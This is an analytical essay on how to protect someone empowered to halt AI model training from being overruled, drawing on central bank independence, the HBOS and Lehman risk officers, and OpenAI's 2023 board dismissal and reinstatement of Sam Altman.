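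Choosing the right person achieves little if the government can replace them easily. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) scored the legal independence of central banks in 72 countries over four decades and counted how often each bank's governor changed.

In industrial countries, greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation. In developing countries it was not, but inflation was higher where governors changed more often. Argentina had the highest turnover, with a new governor about once a year on average. A fixed term in law means little if the governor usually leaves when the finance minister does.

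Turnover is an imperfect measure too. A governor who always obeys the government may keep the job for decades, and a government may dismiss a governor because inflation is already high, in which case inflation causes the turnover. Later work by Cukierman and other colleagues also linked frequent turnover to slower economic growth, but this fits either explanation, since badly run countries may have frequent turnover, high inflation and slow growth.

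Politicians can also put pressure on central bankers without dismissing them. Halac and Yared cite research by Carola Binder, who found that on average about 10% of central banks face political pressure, and that this pressure is associated with higher and more persistent inflation.

### The Federal Reserve disputes of 2025 and 2026

Fed governors have strong legal protection, because a president may remove them only "for cause", such as neglect of duty. No president tried to dismiss one until August 2025, when Donald Trump announced that he was firing Lisa Cook. He had been demanding much lower interest rates. As cause, he cited allegations that she had made false statements on mortgage applications before joining the Board. Cook, who had not been charged with any crime, denied the allegations and called them a pretext for removing her over interest rates. She sued, and a judge let her stay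 in office while the case continued.

The Supreme Court left that order in place on 29 June 2026 by five votes to four. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Trump had not given Cook the procedure the law required, so she could not properly dispute the allegations, according to Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026). The court did not decide whether the allegations were true or whether they would justify dismissal.

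On the same day, the court ruled that presidents may dismiss the heads of other independent agencies at will, despite laws that require cause (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*). Roberts based the exception for the Fed on its unusual structure and on a tradition dating to the country's first national banks. A new federal agency with the power to halt AI training would have no such history, so Congress probably could not give its leaders the same protection.

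To supply the missing procedure, Trump formed a committee on 7 October to investigate Cook and recommend whether there was cause to remove her. Its members are his economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, and the heads of two federal agencies, and a closed hearing is due on 14 December, according to Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026). Cook's lawyers called the committee "demonstrably biased", as quoted in PBS News' *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026). By mid-November Cook had indicated that she would not take part and had described the process as a front for a decision already made, according to Jarvis's *Fed's Cook Calls Trump Panel A 'Façade' To Justify Ouster* (2026).

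A rule that allows dismissal only for cause is therefore no stronger than the body that decides what counts as a cause. If the appointer chooses that body, the rule mostly just delays a dismissal. But delay can be valuable, as Rogoff argued, and Cook was still voting on interest rates 15 months after Trump tried to fire her.

The Fed changed chairs during the same dispute. Jerome Powell, whom Trump had appointed chair in his first term, refused to cut rates as fast as the president wanted. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation, officially about the cost of renovating Fed buildings and what Powell had told the Senate about it. A judge threw out the department's subpoenas after finding that their purpose was to "harass" Powell, according to CBS News' *Senate confirms Kevin Warsh as Fed chair* (2026). Thom Tillis, a senator from Trump's party, blocked all Fed nominations in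 committee until prosecutors dropped the case, which they did in April.

The Senate confirmed Kevin Warsh as Powell's successor on 13 May by 54 votes to 45, the most partisan vote ever for a Fed chair (Mena, 2026, *Kevin Warsh confirmed as Fed chair, succeeding Jerome Powell*). Inflation had just reached 3.8%, above the Fed's 2% target.

Warsh's record could support two different forecasts. He presented himself as strict on inflation earlier in his career, but more recently argued that AI and other technologies could speed up growth without raising inflation, which brought him closer to Trump's position, according to WSOC-TV's *Who is Fed chair nominee Kevin Warsh?* Evidence may have changed his mind. But an ambitious candidate who knew what the president wanted to hear would have said much the same, so these later statements are weaker evidence of his views than ones he made with no job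 in prospect. Warsh told senators that Trump had never asked him to promise rate cuts and that he would never make such a promise.

In Rogoff's model, the government deliberately appoints someone stricter on inflation than itself, but Trump made clear he wanted a chair less strict than Powell. The law on Fed appointments allows this, and if an AI developer's executives choose who holds the halt decision, they could likewise pick someone less strict.

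Warsh has only one of the committee's 12 votes, and Powell has another. Chairs usually leave the Fed when their term as chair ends, but Powell chose to remain a governor, citing the attacks on the bank's independence. His term runs until January 2028, so staying also denies Trump a vacancy to fill. In November the Democrats won control of the Senate, which must confirm any new governor. Nick Timiraos of the *Wall Street Journal* called this possibly the strongest check yet on Trump's efforts, in posts that appear in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kevin Warsh Inherits a Fed Board He Cannot Reshape* (2026). He described the earlier checks (Tillis's blockade, Powell's decision to stay and the court rulings) as piecemeal.

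Much of this protection depended on particular people choosing to use discretionary powers. No senate confirms the members of a company's safety committee, so a delegate at an AI developer would have far fewer such allies.

### Does a strict central bank make recessions worse?

Rogoff's model predicts that a stricter central banker will deliver steadier prices but less steady output. The first cross-country studies found the steadier prices but not the less steady output. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 industrial countries from 1955 to 1988. Those with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation, and their growth was neither slower nor more variable. Other economists who found the same pattern called independence a free lunch.

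Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer were less sure. In their chapter of the 1994 conference volume, they plotted the variability of inflation against the variability of growth for industrial countries from 1960 to 1992. Countries with steadier inflation also tended to have steadier growth, although the relationship was no longer statistically significant when Greece was excluded. If the countries had faced similar shocks and differed only in how strict their central banks were, steadier inflation should have gone with less steady growth.

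This does not refute Rogoff, because countries do not face similar shocks. In his model, a country with a lenient central banker (λ' = 1) and large shocks (σ² = 4) has a variance of 1 for both inflation and output. A second country with a strict banker (λ' = 0.31) and small shocks (σ² = 1) has a variance of about 0.06 for inflation and 0.58 for output. The second country does better on both counts, so the comparison hides the drawback of its strict banker, which is that its output variance would have been only 0.25 under a lenient one.

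Debelle and Fischer think something like this happens in practice. Countries with independent central banks tend to have more disciplined governments, which cause fewer shocks. The banks may also have better staff.

Laurence Ball pointed out at the same conference that a central bank does not have to choose between steady prices and steady output when the shock is a change in spending. If military spending surges, for example, higher interest rates hold back both output and inflation. Rogoff's trade-off comes from supply shocks, such as an oil crisis, so it will be hard to detect in years with few of them.

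Comparing two countries with well-run central banks reduces some of these problems. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, was famously independent and strict. Debelle and Fischer compared it with the Fed, using quarterly figures from 1960 to 1992.

| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Average inflation per quarter | 1.19% | 0.84% |
| Variance of inflation | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Average growth per quarter | 0.73% | 0.73% |
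| Variance of growth | 0.88 | 1.42 |

This is the pattern Rogoff predicted. Germany had lower and steadier inflation and the same average growth, but its growth was less steady. Two countries are too few to establish a general rule, and they differ in many ways besides their central banks.

Debelle and Fischer also measured the sacrifice ratio, which is the output a country loses for each percentage point by which inflation falls. Under Volcker, the United States lost output worth 16.2% of GDP while inflation fell by 8.8 points, a ratio of 1.8. In the early and mid-1980s, Germany lost output worth 21.2% of GDP while inflation fell by about 6 points, a ratio of 3.6. Across industrial countries since 1962, recessions involved larger output losses where the central bank was more independent, and this relationship was statistically significant. Adam Posen had separately found the same relationship.

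This result is awkward for Rogoff's argument. If people trust a strict central bank, its announcement that inflation will fall should lower their expectations at once and reduce the losses from bringing inflation down. Debelle and Fischer found that independent banks still had higher losses after accounting for their lower starting inflation and for differences in labour markets. They concluded that workers and employers do not simply trust an independent bank to lower inflation, and that it has to prove its toughness repeatedly.

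Volcker's ratio was the lowest of the four American episodes they examined, even though his policy was the harshest. Ball's comparisons across countries suggest a reason, since he found that bringing inflation down quickly does less economic harm than doing it gradually. In Jeffrey Fuhrer's model of the American economy, the gradual approach does less harm, because existing wage contracts cannot adjust to a sudden change. The conference did not settle the question.

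From this evidence, Debelle and Fischer argued that a central bank can be too independent. They distinguished the freedom to choose a goal from the freedom to decide how to reach it, and thought that elected governments should set a clear goal and hold the bank to account. A developer could divide the halt decision in the same way. Its board, or a regulator, would publish the halt threshold in advance, and the delegate would decide whether a model's risk exceeded it. This would stop a delegate from quietly adopting a threshold of 0.1%. But the delegate would still have much discretion, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a risk was 1% or 4%.

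### Countries that already disliked inflation

None of these comparisons shows that independence causes low inflation. A public that strongly dislikes inflation will elect governments that avoid it, and may also demand an independent central bank. Inflation would then be low mainly because of the public's attitude. Posen made a similar argument about the financial industry, which he believed both opposes inflation and defends the central bank's independence. Robert Hall argued that Germany's system of wage bargaining did at least as much as the Bundesbank to keep inflation down.

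Economists have tried to separate these explanations. One study that Debelle and Fischer cite added measures of the power of organised labour, the government's political leaning and the size of the public sector, but none helped to explain inflation once it included central bank independence. This result counts somewhat against Hall's explanation. Public attitudes are harder to measure than union membership, so Posen's explanation and the one based on public opinion remain possible.

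Many measures of central bank independence give a bank a higher score if the law requires it to put stable prices first. Debelle and Fischer remarked that this makes the link between independence and low inflation almost true by definition, except that countries do not always follow their laws. The scores also describe institutions, whereas Rogoff's proposal concerns the preferences of the person in charge. Burns and Volcker worked under much the same legal protections but produced very different inflation.

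Results from developing countries give Posen some support. Many of those countries had laws protecting the central bank, but the laws were not associated with lower inflation, perhaps because nobody with enough influence wanted to enforce them. A developer that wrote a protected safety committee into its charter would have the same problem if its investors, customers and staff all wanted faster releases.

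## Risk officers in banks before the 2008 crisis

A bank's risk officer resembles someone holding an AI developer's halt decision more closely than a central banker does. Risk officers work inside a company that competes for customers, and their job is to object when colleagues lend or trade too riskily. Objecting often means giving up profit that a rival will take instead. The company also pays them, and the executives they are meant to restrain may be able to remove them. Paul Moore at the British bank HBOS and Madelyn Antoncic at the American investment bank Lehman Brothers both lost their posts before their banks collapsed in autumn 2008.

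### Paul Moore at HBOS

Moore, a barrister and former partner at the accounting firm KPMG, was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS in 2004. His department checked that the bank's managers followed the rules of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), Britain's financial regulator at the time. He reported to the chief financial officer, Mike Ellis.

The chief executive, James Crosby, could dismiss Moore and did so that November, writing that the decision was "mine and mine alone". HBOS had no set procedure for making someone so senior redundant, according to the official inquiry, the FCA and PRA's *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015). (The FCA and PRA are the two regulators that replaced the FSA.)

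Moore described his warnings in a 2009 memorandum to a parliamentary committee, which *A Case Study in Risk Management Failure* (van Deventer, 2009) reprints. His department had reviewed the sales culture at HBOS and concluded that it was out of control. Moore says he told the board to consider how fast sales could grow without putting customers and staff at risk, and that the company secretary left this out of the minutes. Ellis thought the minutes were fine. Moore also told the board's audit committee that some managers had behaved unacceptably towards his team, and Ellis reprimanded him for it. Moore says he was reprimanded again for suggesting that someone in his job needed a direct line to the non-executive directors, the board members who do not help run the company.

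Moore sued for unfair dismissal, claiming that HBOS had punished him for doing his job. The bank settled in 2005 for what he calls substantial damages, and he accepted a gagging order, which he later broke. The settlement does not show who was right, because companies sometimes settle weak claims to avoid publicity.

The Financial Services Authority (FSA, 2009) rejected Moore's account, citing an investigation by KPMG, which had interviewed 28 people and found no evidence that he lost his job for being too robust. KPMG thought his poor relationships with important colleagues were a key factor, and it told the FSA that the non-executive directors had been outspoken in criticising him. Moore, however, quotes the chairman of the audit committee praising his work that November.

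KPMG was also the bank's auditor, so it had an interest in keeping the bank as a client. The FCA and PRA later called its appointment to investigate inappropriate even by the standards of the time. They were less critical of KPMG in other respects, noting that the investigation seemed comprehensive, that Moore had not objected to the firm at the outset, and that Crosby had complained that it interviewed "far too many people for far too long".

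KPMG may well have been right about the relationships. But anyone whose job is to challenge colleagues will annoy some of them, so an appointer who wants to remove a cautious delegate can nearly always cite bad relationships as the reason. The next risk officer will probably draw the same lesson whether or not that reason is genuine.

The next officer, Jo Dawson, was not a risk specialist, and her new duties included overseeing a sales operation she had previously been responsible for. The FSA worried about this conflict and about how open she would be with regulators. Crosby replied that she had to succeed because she could use the job as "a launch pad for a more senior role". But someone who hopes for promotion has a strong reason not to obstruct the chief executive. The FSA delayed her appointment, then approved it after hearing KPMG's preliminary findings.

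Keeping Moore would probably not have saved HBOS. The bank failed because of reckless corporate lending, careless expansion abroad and heavy dependence on funding from financial markets. Moore's allegations to the FSA in December 2004 mostly concerned his dismissal, his successor and the retail division, and he said then that he got on well with the other divisions. Yet a parliamentary commission found that losses in the corporate, international and treasury divisions would have bankrupted HBOS by themselves (UK Parliament, *Failure of HBOS linked to "colossal failure of senior management"*, 2013). Moore says he also warned that the whole bank was growing too fast and endangered financial stability. If so, he was right about the danger, but it is unclear how specific he was about its source.

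Crosby resigned as deputy chairman of the FSA in February 2009, after Moore's evidence became public, as The Independent's *FSA was concerned about HBOS for years* reported. In the override models, a penalty for removing the delegate works because the appointer expects it when deciding whether to remove them. Crosby's penalty came more than four years after he dismissed Moore, and probably only because the bank had failed.

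### Madelyn Antoncic at Lehman Brothers

Antoncic was Lehman's chief risk officer, responsible for measuring and limiting risk across the firm. Her former department had about 450 professionals by the spring of 2008, so Lehman had enough people to measure its risks.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, created by Congress, reported in 2011 that Antoncic had warned against taking on too much risk as pressure to keep up with other investment banks grew. In late 2007, Lehman moved her to a policy job dealing with government regulators. Christopher O'Meara, until then the chief financial officer, took over risk management.

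Lehman's senior executives could reassign Antoncic, and any appeal would have gone to a board chaired by the chief executive, Richard Fuld. It is harder to tell than in Moore's case whether her warnings led to the move. Large firms often move senior people around, and Antoncic kept a senior position, so investigators had no dismissal to examine. That makes reassignment an attractive way for an appointer to remove someone cautious.

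Lehman had begun to ignore its risk limits while she was still in charge of them. Anton Valukas, whom the bankruptcy court appointed to examine the collapse, described one case in testimony to the House Financial Services Committee (2010). In late 2006 management decided to disregard the limit on the size of any single transaction because the firm had lost profitable deals by observing it. Lehman then closed dozens of transactions far above the limit. The executives were responding to the competitive loss represented by b in the halt model.

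Lehman also had a limit on how much the whole firm could expect to lose in a bad year. Management raised it from $2.3 billion to $4 billion in about twelve months (Valukas, 2010, *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*). According to Courthouse News's summary of Valukas's findings, Lehman raised its limits when it exceeded them. HBOS regularly raised limits that it was about to breach, and the FCA and PRA found no sign that its board had questioned this.

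Keeping Antoncic in office would therefore not have been enough, because the executives could set aside her limits without an argument, a vote or a public explanation. Legal liability did not deter them much either. Valukas thought their risk decisions were questionable in retrospect but within the wide discretion American law gives executives in running a business.

Regulators could have intervened when Lehman exceeded its limits. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the firm's main regulator, knew this was happening and "simply acquiesced", Valukas said in testimony quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2010). From March 2008 the SEC and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York also had teams inside Lehman monitoring its finances. The Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, said the Fed was not Lehman's supervisor and could do little except let it fail, while the SEC's chairman admitted that its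 supervision programme had always been understaffed. Amodei's proposal to embed outside evaluators at AI developers would have the same problem if nobody had both the power and the will to act on their findings.

### Did banks with stronger risk officers lose less?

Moore and Antoncic are well known because their banks failed. Their cases don't include a bank that removed a cautious officer and survived, or one where such an officer stayed and prevented losses. Researchers have to compare many banks to study those outcomes.

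Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) using information they collected by hand. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer who was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid executives and earned a large fraction of the chief executive's pay. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and included an independent director with financial experience. Because these features tend to occur together, Ellul and Yerramilli combined them into one index using principal component analysis, a statistical method that chose the weights that best captured the differences between banks.

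The index measures the officer's status and the board's attention, not how much anyone disliked losses, so a highly paid officer who liked taking risks would raise a bank's score. In Rogoff's terms, it is closer to a measure of independence than of conservatism.

Banks with a high score in 2006 held fewer mortgage securities without government backing and traded fewer derivatives. During the crisis, they had fewer bad loans, and their profits and share prices held up better, according to the 2013 version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*. They also had lower tail risk, meaning their shares lost less on the worst days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year predicted lower tail risk in the next.

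Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, looked at whom the risk officer reported to at up to 372 American banks. Where the officer reported directly to the board rather than to the chief executive or another manager, the bank's share price and return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' investment) suffered less. This is close to the reporting line Moore had asked for. More familiar features of good governance, such as an independent board, mostly made no measurable difference, and some were associated with worse results.

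Both outcomes that Aebi and his co-authors measured describe how shareholders fared, so they understate the value of a risk officer who protects depositors and taxpayers at the shareholders' expense. The people most at risk from a dangerous AI model are also mostly outside the company.

### Whether caution came first

A cautious bank may choose both safer loans and a stronger risk officer. Suppose half of all banks are cautious and lose 4% in a crisis, while the other half are bold and lose 10%, regardless of who their risk officer is. If 80% of the cautious banks have a strong officer but only 20% of the bold ones do, banks with strong officers will lose 5.2% on average and the others 8.8%. Strong officers would appear to reduce losses even though they had no effect on them.

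Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out by comparing each bank with itself over time. A bank's long-standing caution stays the same from year to year, so it cannot explain why the bank's risk fell when its score rose. They also accounted for the possible effect of a bank's past risk on its later controls, as when a bank strengthens them after a scare. Higher scores were still associated with lower risk after both checks.

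These checks would still miss a bank whose board became more cautious and, at about the same time, promoted its risk officer and sold its riskiest assets. *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015), a review of this research, notes that the limited evidence suggests a bank's overall governance determines how strong its risk function is. An AI developer that copies the job title and reporting line of a successful bank's risk officer may therefore not get the same results.

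### Protection after the crisis

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international banking standards, revised its guidance in *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015). Under the revised guidance, the board or its risk committee should approve the appointment and dismissal of a chief risk officer and other changes to the position. The guidance also states that a bank that removes the officer should announce this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

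The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026), the current text, keeps these protections. The board or its risk committee should also review the officer's pay and budget, and the officer should be able to meet them without executives present. The officer should not run any business that earns revenue. Risk managers should not oversee activities they used to manage, a rule that would have been an obstacle to Dawson's appointment. These are guidelines, and each country decides how to apply them. The Swiss regulator FINMA, for example, requires a bank's governing body to appoint and remove the chief risk officer itself.

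According to the guidance, some banks let the risk officer veto loans but not approve them, because an officer who has approved a loan is badly placed to criticise it later. A developer could similarly let its delegate stop a release without ever asking the delegate to endorse one.

Under these rules Lehman would have needed its board's approval to move Antoncic and would have had to discuss the reasons with the SEC. This would have made the move more awkward, but a board chaired by Fuld might well have agreed, and the SEC had not objected to much worse. The rules would have helped Moore less, because he was not the chief risk officer and the specific rules on removal cover only that post. Even if they had covered him, the non-executive directors whose approval Crosby would have needed were, on KPMG's account, among Moore's critics.

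The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 originally required American bank holding companies with more than $10 billion of assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer too. Because the law compelled these banks to act, researchers could better separate the effects of risk oversight from the caution of banks that adopt it voluntarily. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) used the law as a natural experiment in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* and found no reduction in risk that they could attribute to either requirement.

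*Risk governance*, another study of American banks, is more encouraging. It found that banks whose boards adopted formal practices for deciding how much risk to accept performed better afterwards, and that these practices were closely linked to tail risk. But this is again an association, and better-run banks may have been more likely to adopt them.

Risk officers may still be useful despite the disappointing result for Dodd-Frank. Regulators were tightening many other rules on large banks in the same years, which may have left little for a new officer to add. But the result also fits the histories of HBOS and Lehman. Even if a law requires a bank to have a risk officer, a bank that does not want to be restrained can appoint someone agreeable, or appoint someone strict and ignore them.

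## OpenAI's board in November 2023

Moore and Antoncic worked for the executives they had to restrain. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered to a nonprofit board that owed no duty to investors and could dismiss him. Four directors did so on 17 November. Within five days he had an agreement to return, and by the end of the month three of the four directors had left the board.

The case shows what can happen to people with strong legal independence when staff and investors oppose their decision. It can't show how well cautious people judge a dangerous model, because the directors had not ordered a halt and their stated reason for firing Altman was that he had not been candid with them.

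### A duty to the mission

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. Returns for investors and employees were capped, at 100 times the investment for the first round. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's charter came first, even at the expense of their stakes (OpenAI, 2019). Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes the subsidiary's operating agreement, under which the duty to the mission took "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

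Only a minority of OpenAI's directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without a stake could vote when the mission might conflict with investors' interests. On paper, the outside directors were like the insulated delegate in the halt model, who does not feel the competitive loss b. *Non-profit motives* reports that a majority of directors could add or remove members and that the board answered only to itself.

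The clearest attempt to put a cautious person on the board came in 2017, when the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended giving OpenAI $30 million over three years. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility for overseeing safety and governance. He left the board after his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped found Anthropic, and he later advocated the changes to Anthropic's pause commitment.

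Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in September 2021. OpenAI (2021) presented her appointment as a step towards safe and responsible deployment, and its co-founder Greg Brockman praised her thinking about long-term risks, so the executives had welcomed a director known for taking the dangers seriously. Among the other directors, Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Will Hurd was a former congressman whom OpenAI recruited for his knowledge of public policy.

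In 2019 five of the eight directors came from outside the company. By November 2023 the board had six directors: D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner from outside, and the co-founders Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The outsiders could no longer dismiss Altman without a co-founder's vote.

In *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, Hetzner (2024) reports that Altman tried to push Toner off the board that autumn. The pretext was an academic paper she had co-written, which praised Anthropic for delaying the release of its chatbot. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted by Willison (2023), argued that removing her would have given Altman a majority and let him fill the empty seats with allies. The founders would have held three of the five remaining seats, but Gwern's argument depends on Sutskever siding with Altman, and Sutskever was by then building a case against him.

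### From dismissal to return

Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had been weighing his concerns about Altman for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026) reports that he sent secret memos to three other directors in the autumn. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, he had collected about seventy pages of internal messages and sent them in a disappearing form because he feared Altman.

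On Friday 17 November the four directors announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023), but gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned within hours. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that three senior researchers also left that day. They included Jakub Pachocki, who later became OpenAI's chief scientist, and Aleksander Madry, who led a team that evaluated AI risks.

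Altman spent the weekend organising what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" from his house in San Francisco. The directors then replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch.

By Monday 20 November, Microsoft had announced it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, as Good Morning America later reported. Nearly all of OpenAI's more than 750 employees threatened in a letter to quit unless the board reinstated Altman, according to *Who is Helen Toner the Australian woman ousted from the board*. Sutskever signed the letter. Altman later thanked Microsoft's executives for being "ready to welcome all of us", in a message OpenAI published.

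The directors agreed on 21 November to rehire Altman. Toner and McCauley gave up their seats the next day, and Sutskever also left the board. D'Angelo stayed, alongside two new directors, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. Altman regained his own seat in March 2024.

### The part that safety played

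Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that the board had dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the directors had described their reasons accurately in their public statement and had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OODAloop (2024) reported that Taylor also said the old board had acted in good faith.

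The investigators worked for the board that had replaced Altman's critics, much as KPMG had worked for HBOS. According to The Decoder, Toner and McCauley complained that OpenAI had not shared the full report with anyone inside or outside the company. Without it, outsiders can't tell how the investigators reached their conclusion about Altman's conduct.

Toner's account of the role of safety is fairly close to the review's. In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *AI, US-China relations, and lessons from the OpenAI board* (2025), she said the popular story of "safety versus progress" had no connection to reality. She has also denied reports that a research breakthrough called Q* influenced the decision. Her complaint was that the directors could not trust what Altman told them, including about safety. In an interview covered by *Ex-OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was briefly ousted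 as CEO* (2024), she claimed that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes.

Toner's best-known example is that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. According to The Decoder, Taylor and Summers replied that the underlying model had been available for eight months and that nobody could have foreseen the product's success. This is a reasonable defence of the launch, but it doesn't answer Toner's complaint about oversight, because directors who find out about a release afterwards cannot halt it.

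The dispute reached a federal court in Oakland in spring 2026. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competing company, was suing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft for allegedly betraying the nonprofit's mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Toner testified that no single event had caused the dismissal. She described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, CBS News reported. Sutskever confirmed that his memo had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

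Altman denied trying to deceive the board and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). The three critics' accounts are consistent, but they aren't fully independent, since Toner said the process began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns.

Safety may have mattered more to Sutskever than the official reason suggests. Farrow and Marantz quote him telling another director that he didn't think Altman should "have his finger on the button". He was becoming convinced that OpenAI was close to building AI that could rival human beings, which would have made an untrustworthy chief executive seem more dangerous. This is compatible with WilmerHale's finding. The directors could have thought that honesty mattered more because of what the company was building, without objecting to any particular model.

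### Why the directors gave way

After four of OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board, they held all its votes. Sutskever then changed sides, but the three outside directors still had a majority. Although no court or shareholder overruled them, they agreed to reinstate Altman because the company might have collapsed otherwise.

OpenAI had offered its employees equity since 2019, and that equity would probably have lost most of its value if the company had collapsed. Stakes could be very large for senior staff such as Sutskever, who estimated in court that his was worth about $7 billion by 2026, according to ABC7 News. The agreements employees signed put the mission ahead of their financial claims, but could not oblige them to stay.

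People also had reasons other than money to support Altman's return. Murati had serious complaints about Altman but wanted him back because she thought the directors had not followed "a process that could be trusted", according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for *The Verge*. Sutskever testified that he signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed. Other employees may have liked Altman or followed their colleagues.

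Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI without getting a board seat, as The Fletcher School notes. Its job offer to OpenAI's employees gave it more influence than a seat would have. They could now walk out with less risk to their careers, which made their threat to do so much more credible. Shivon Zilis, a former director whom Musk's lawyers called as a witness, recalled Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, describing his company as "below them, above them, around them".

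The offer also reduced what the directors could achieve by refusing to reinstate Altman. If the staff moved to Microsoft, much the same people would continue building AI, without a nonprofit board overseeing them. In the halt model, f is close to zero in this case, so stopping one developer removes hardly any of the danger. A director who cared only about the mission could therefore have had good reason to let Altman return. Moving hundreds of people would have taken time, so the dismissal might still have slowed development for a while, but the directors had not dismissed Altman to delay it.

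The directors might have kept more support if they had explained themselves. According to Quartz (2026), Altman testified that they gave him little justification beyond the claim that he had been less than forthcoming. Toner says that within hours, outsiders had settled on the story that the board was frightened. She has acknowledged the frustration over how little the directors shared, but has called their reasons long and complicated.

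The directors' difficulty was partly that much of the evidence came from people who feared Altman. According to Toner, these people would not criticise him openly while they expected him to keep his power. To make the dismissal last, the directors therefore needed witnesses to speak publicly before the witnesses knew whether it would.

WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company. Their secrecy was understandable, because they had exactly the four votes they needed and Altman had already tried to remove one of them. But it also left them on Friday evening without a major investor's support and with an interim chief executive who soon wanted Altman back. It would have been safer to prepare a fuller statement and choose an interim leader committed to staying,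 and the board could have done both without telling Microsoft in advance.

### What a committee that ordered a halt would face

Employees with equity and the investors the company depends on would also threaten a halt, because a delay can reduce the company's value. The pressure might be weaker than in 2023, because a six-week delay is temporary, whereas the directors had meant to remove a popular leader permanently. Some employees also joined to work on safety and might support the committee.

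The close-race example can show how much protection a committee needs. At an estimated risk p, a halt leaves the developer worse off by 80 − 1,000p, counting the lost business and the danger avoided. Suppose that staff and investors share the developer's view and can force the committee to back down at a cost to themselves of K, perhaps through lost pay or disruption. They will do so if K is less than 80 − 1,000p, so a halt survives only when

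p ≥ (80 − K)/1,000

If K is 10, the committee can halt only at risks of 7% or more, even if its own threshold is 2%. It can fully apply the 2% threshold only if K is at least 60. A rival's or investor's offer to hire everyone lowers K, and the committee's charter cannot prevent such an offer. The formal override rules discussed earlier set a penalty in advance, whereas here the penalty depends on what jobs and money are available that week.

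Investors have since gained more formal influence at OpenAI. The Fletcher School reports that a $6.6 billion funding round in late 2024 would have turned into debt unless the company adopted a more conventional structure. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, which must advance its mission and consider all its stakeholders, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Not For Private Gain had objected that such a structure would not require directors to put the mission above investors' interests.

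A halt committee should find it easier to explain itself than the 2023 directors did. It could publish test results, whereas the directors would have had to expose colleagues who had complained about their boss. But some results would be dangerous to publish, and many would not persuade people who wanted to go ahead. Toner argues that in AI development generally, the more people have to accept a decision, the more obvious the case for it must be, so a developer may fail to act on something that is "actually pretty unsafe".

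Lack of preparation is the easiest of these problems to fix. The directors could hardly have announced in advance that they might dismiss Altman, but a developer can publish its halt threshold before anyone knows which model will exceed it. It can also ask major investors to accept the rule before they invest, and show its evidence for a halt to outside evaluators who could speak publicly if staff objected.

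The committee would still need executives to carry out its order. If the chief executive refused to stop a training run, the board's last resort would be to dismiss him, and the directors would then face the same threat of mass resignation as in November 2023.

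## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, six months after Altman's return. At first Altman was a member and the committee could only advise. It can now hold back a model whose release OpenAI's rules would allow. Paul Christiano, a researcher who thinks there is a real chance that AI will cause a catastrophe within a year, joined the committee in September 2026.

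### From giving advice to halting a release

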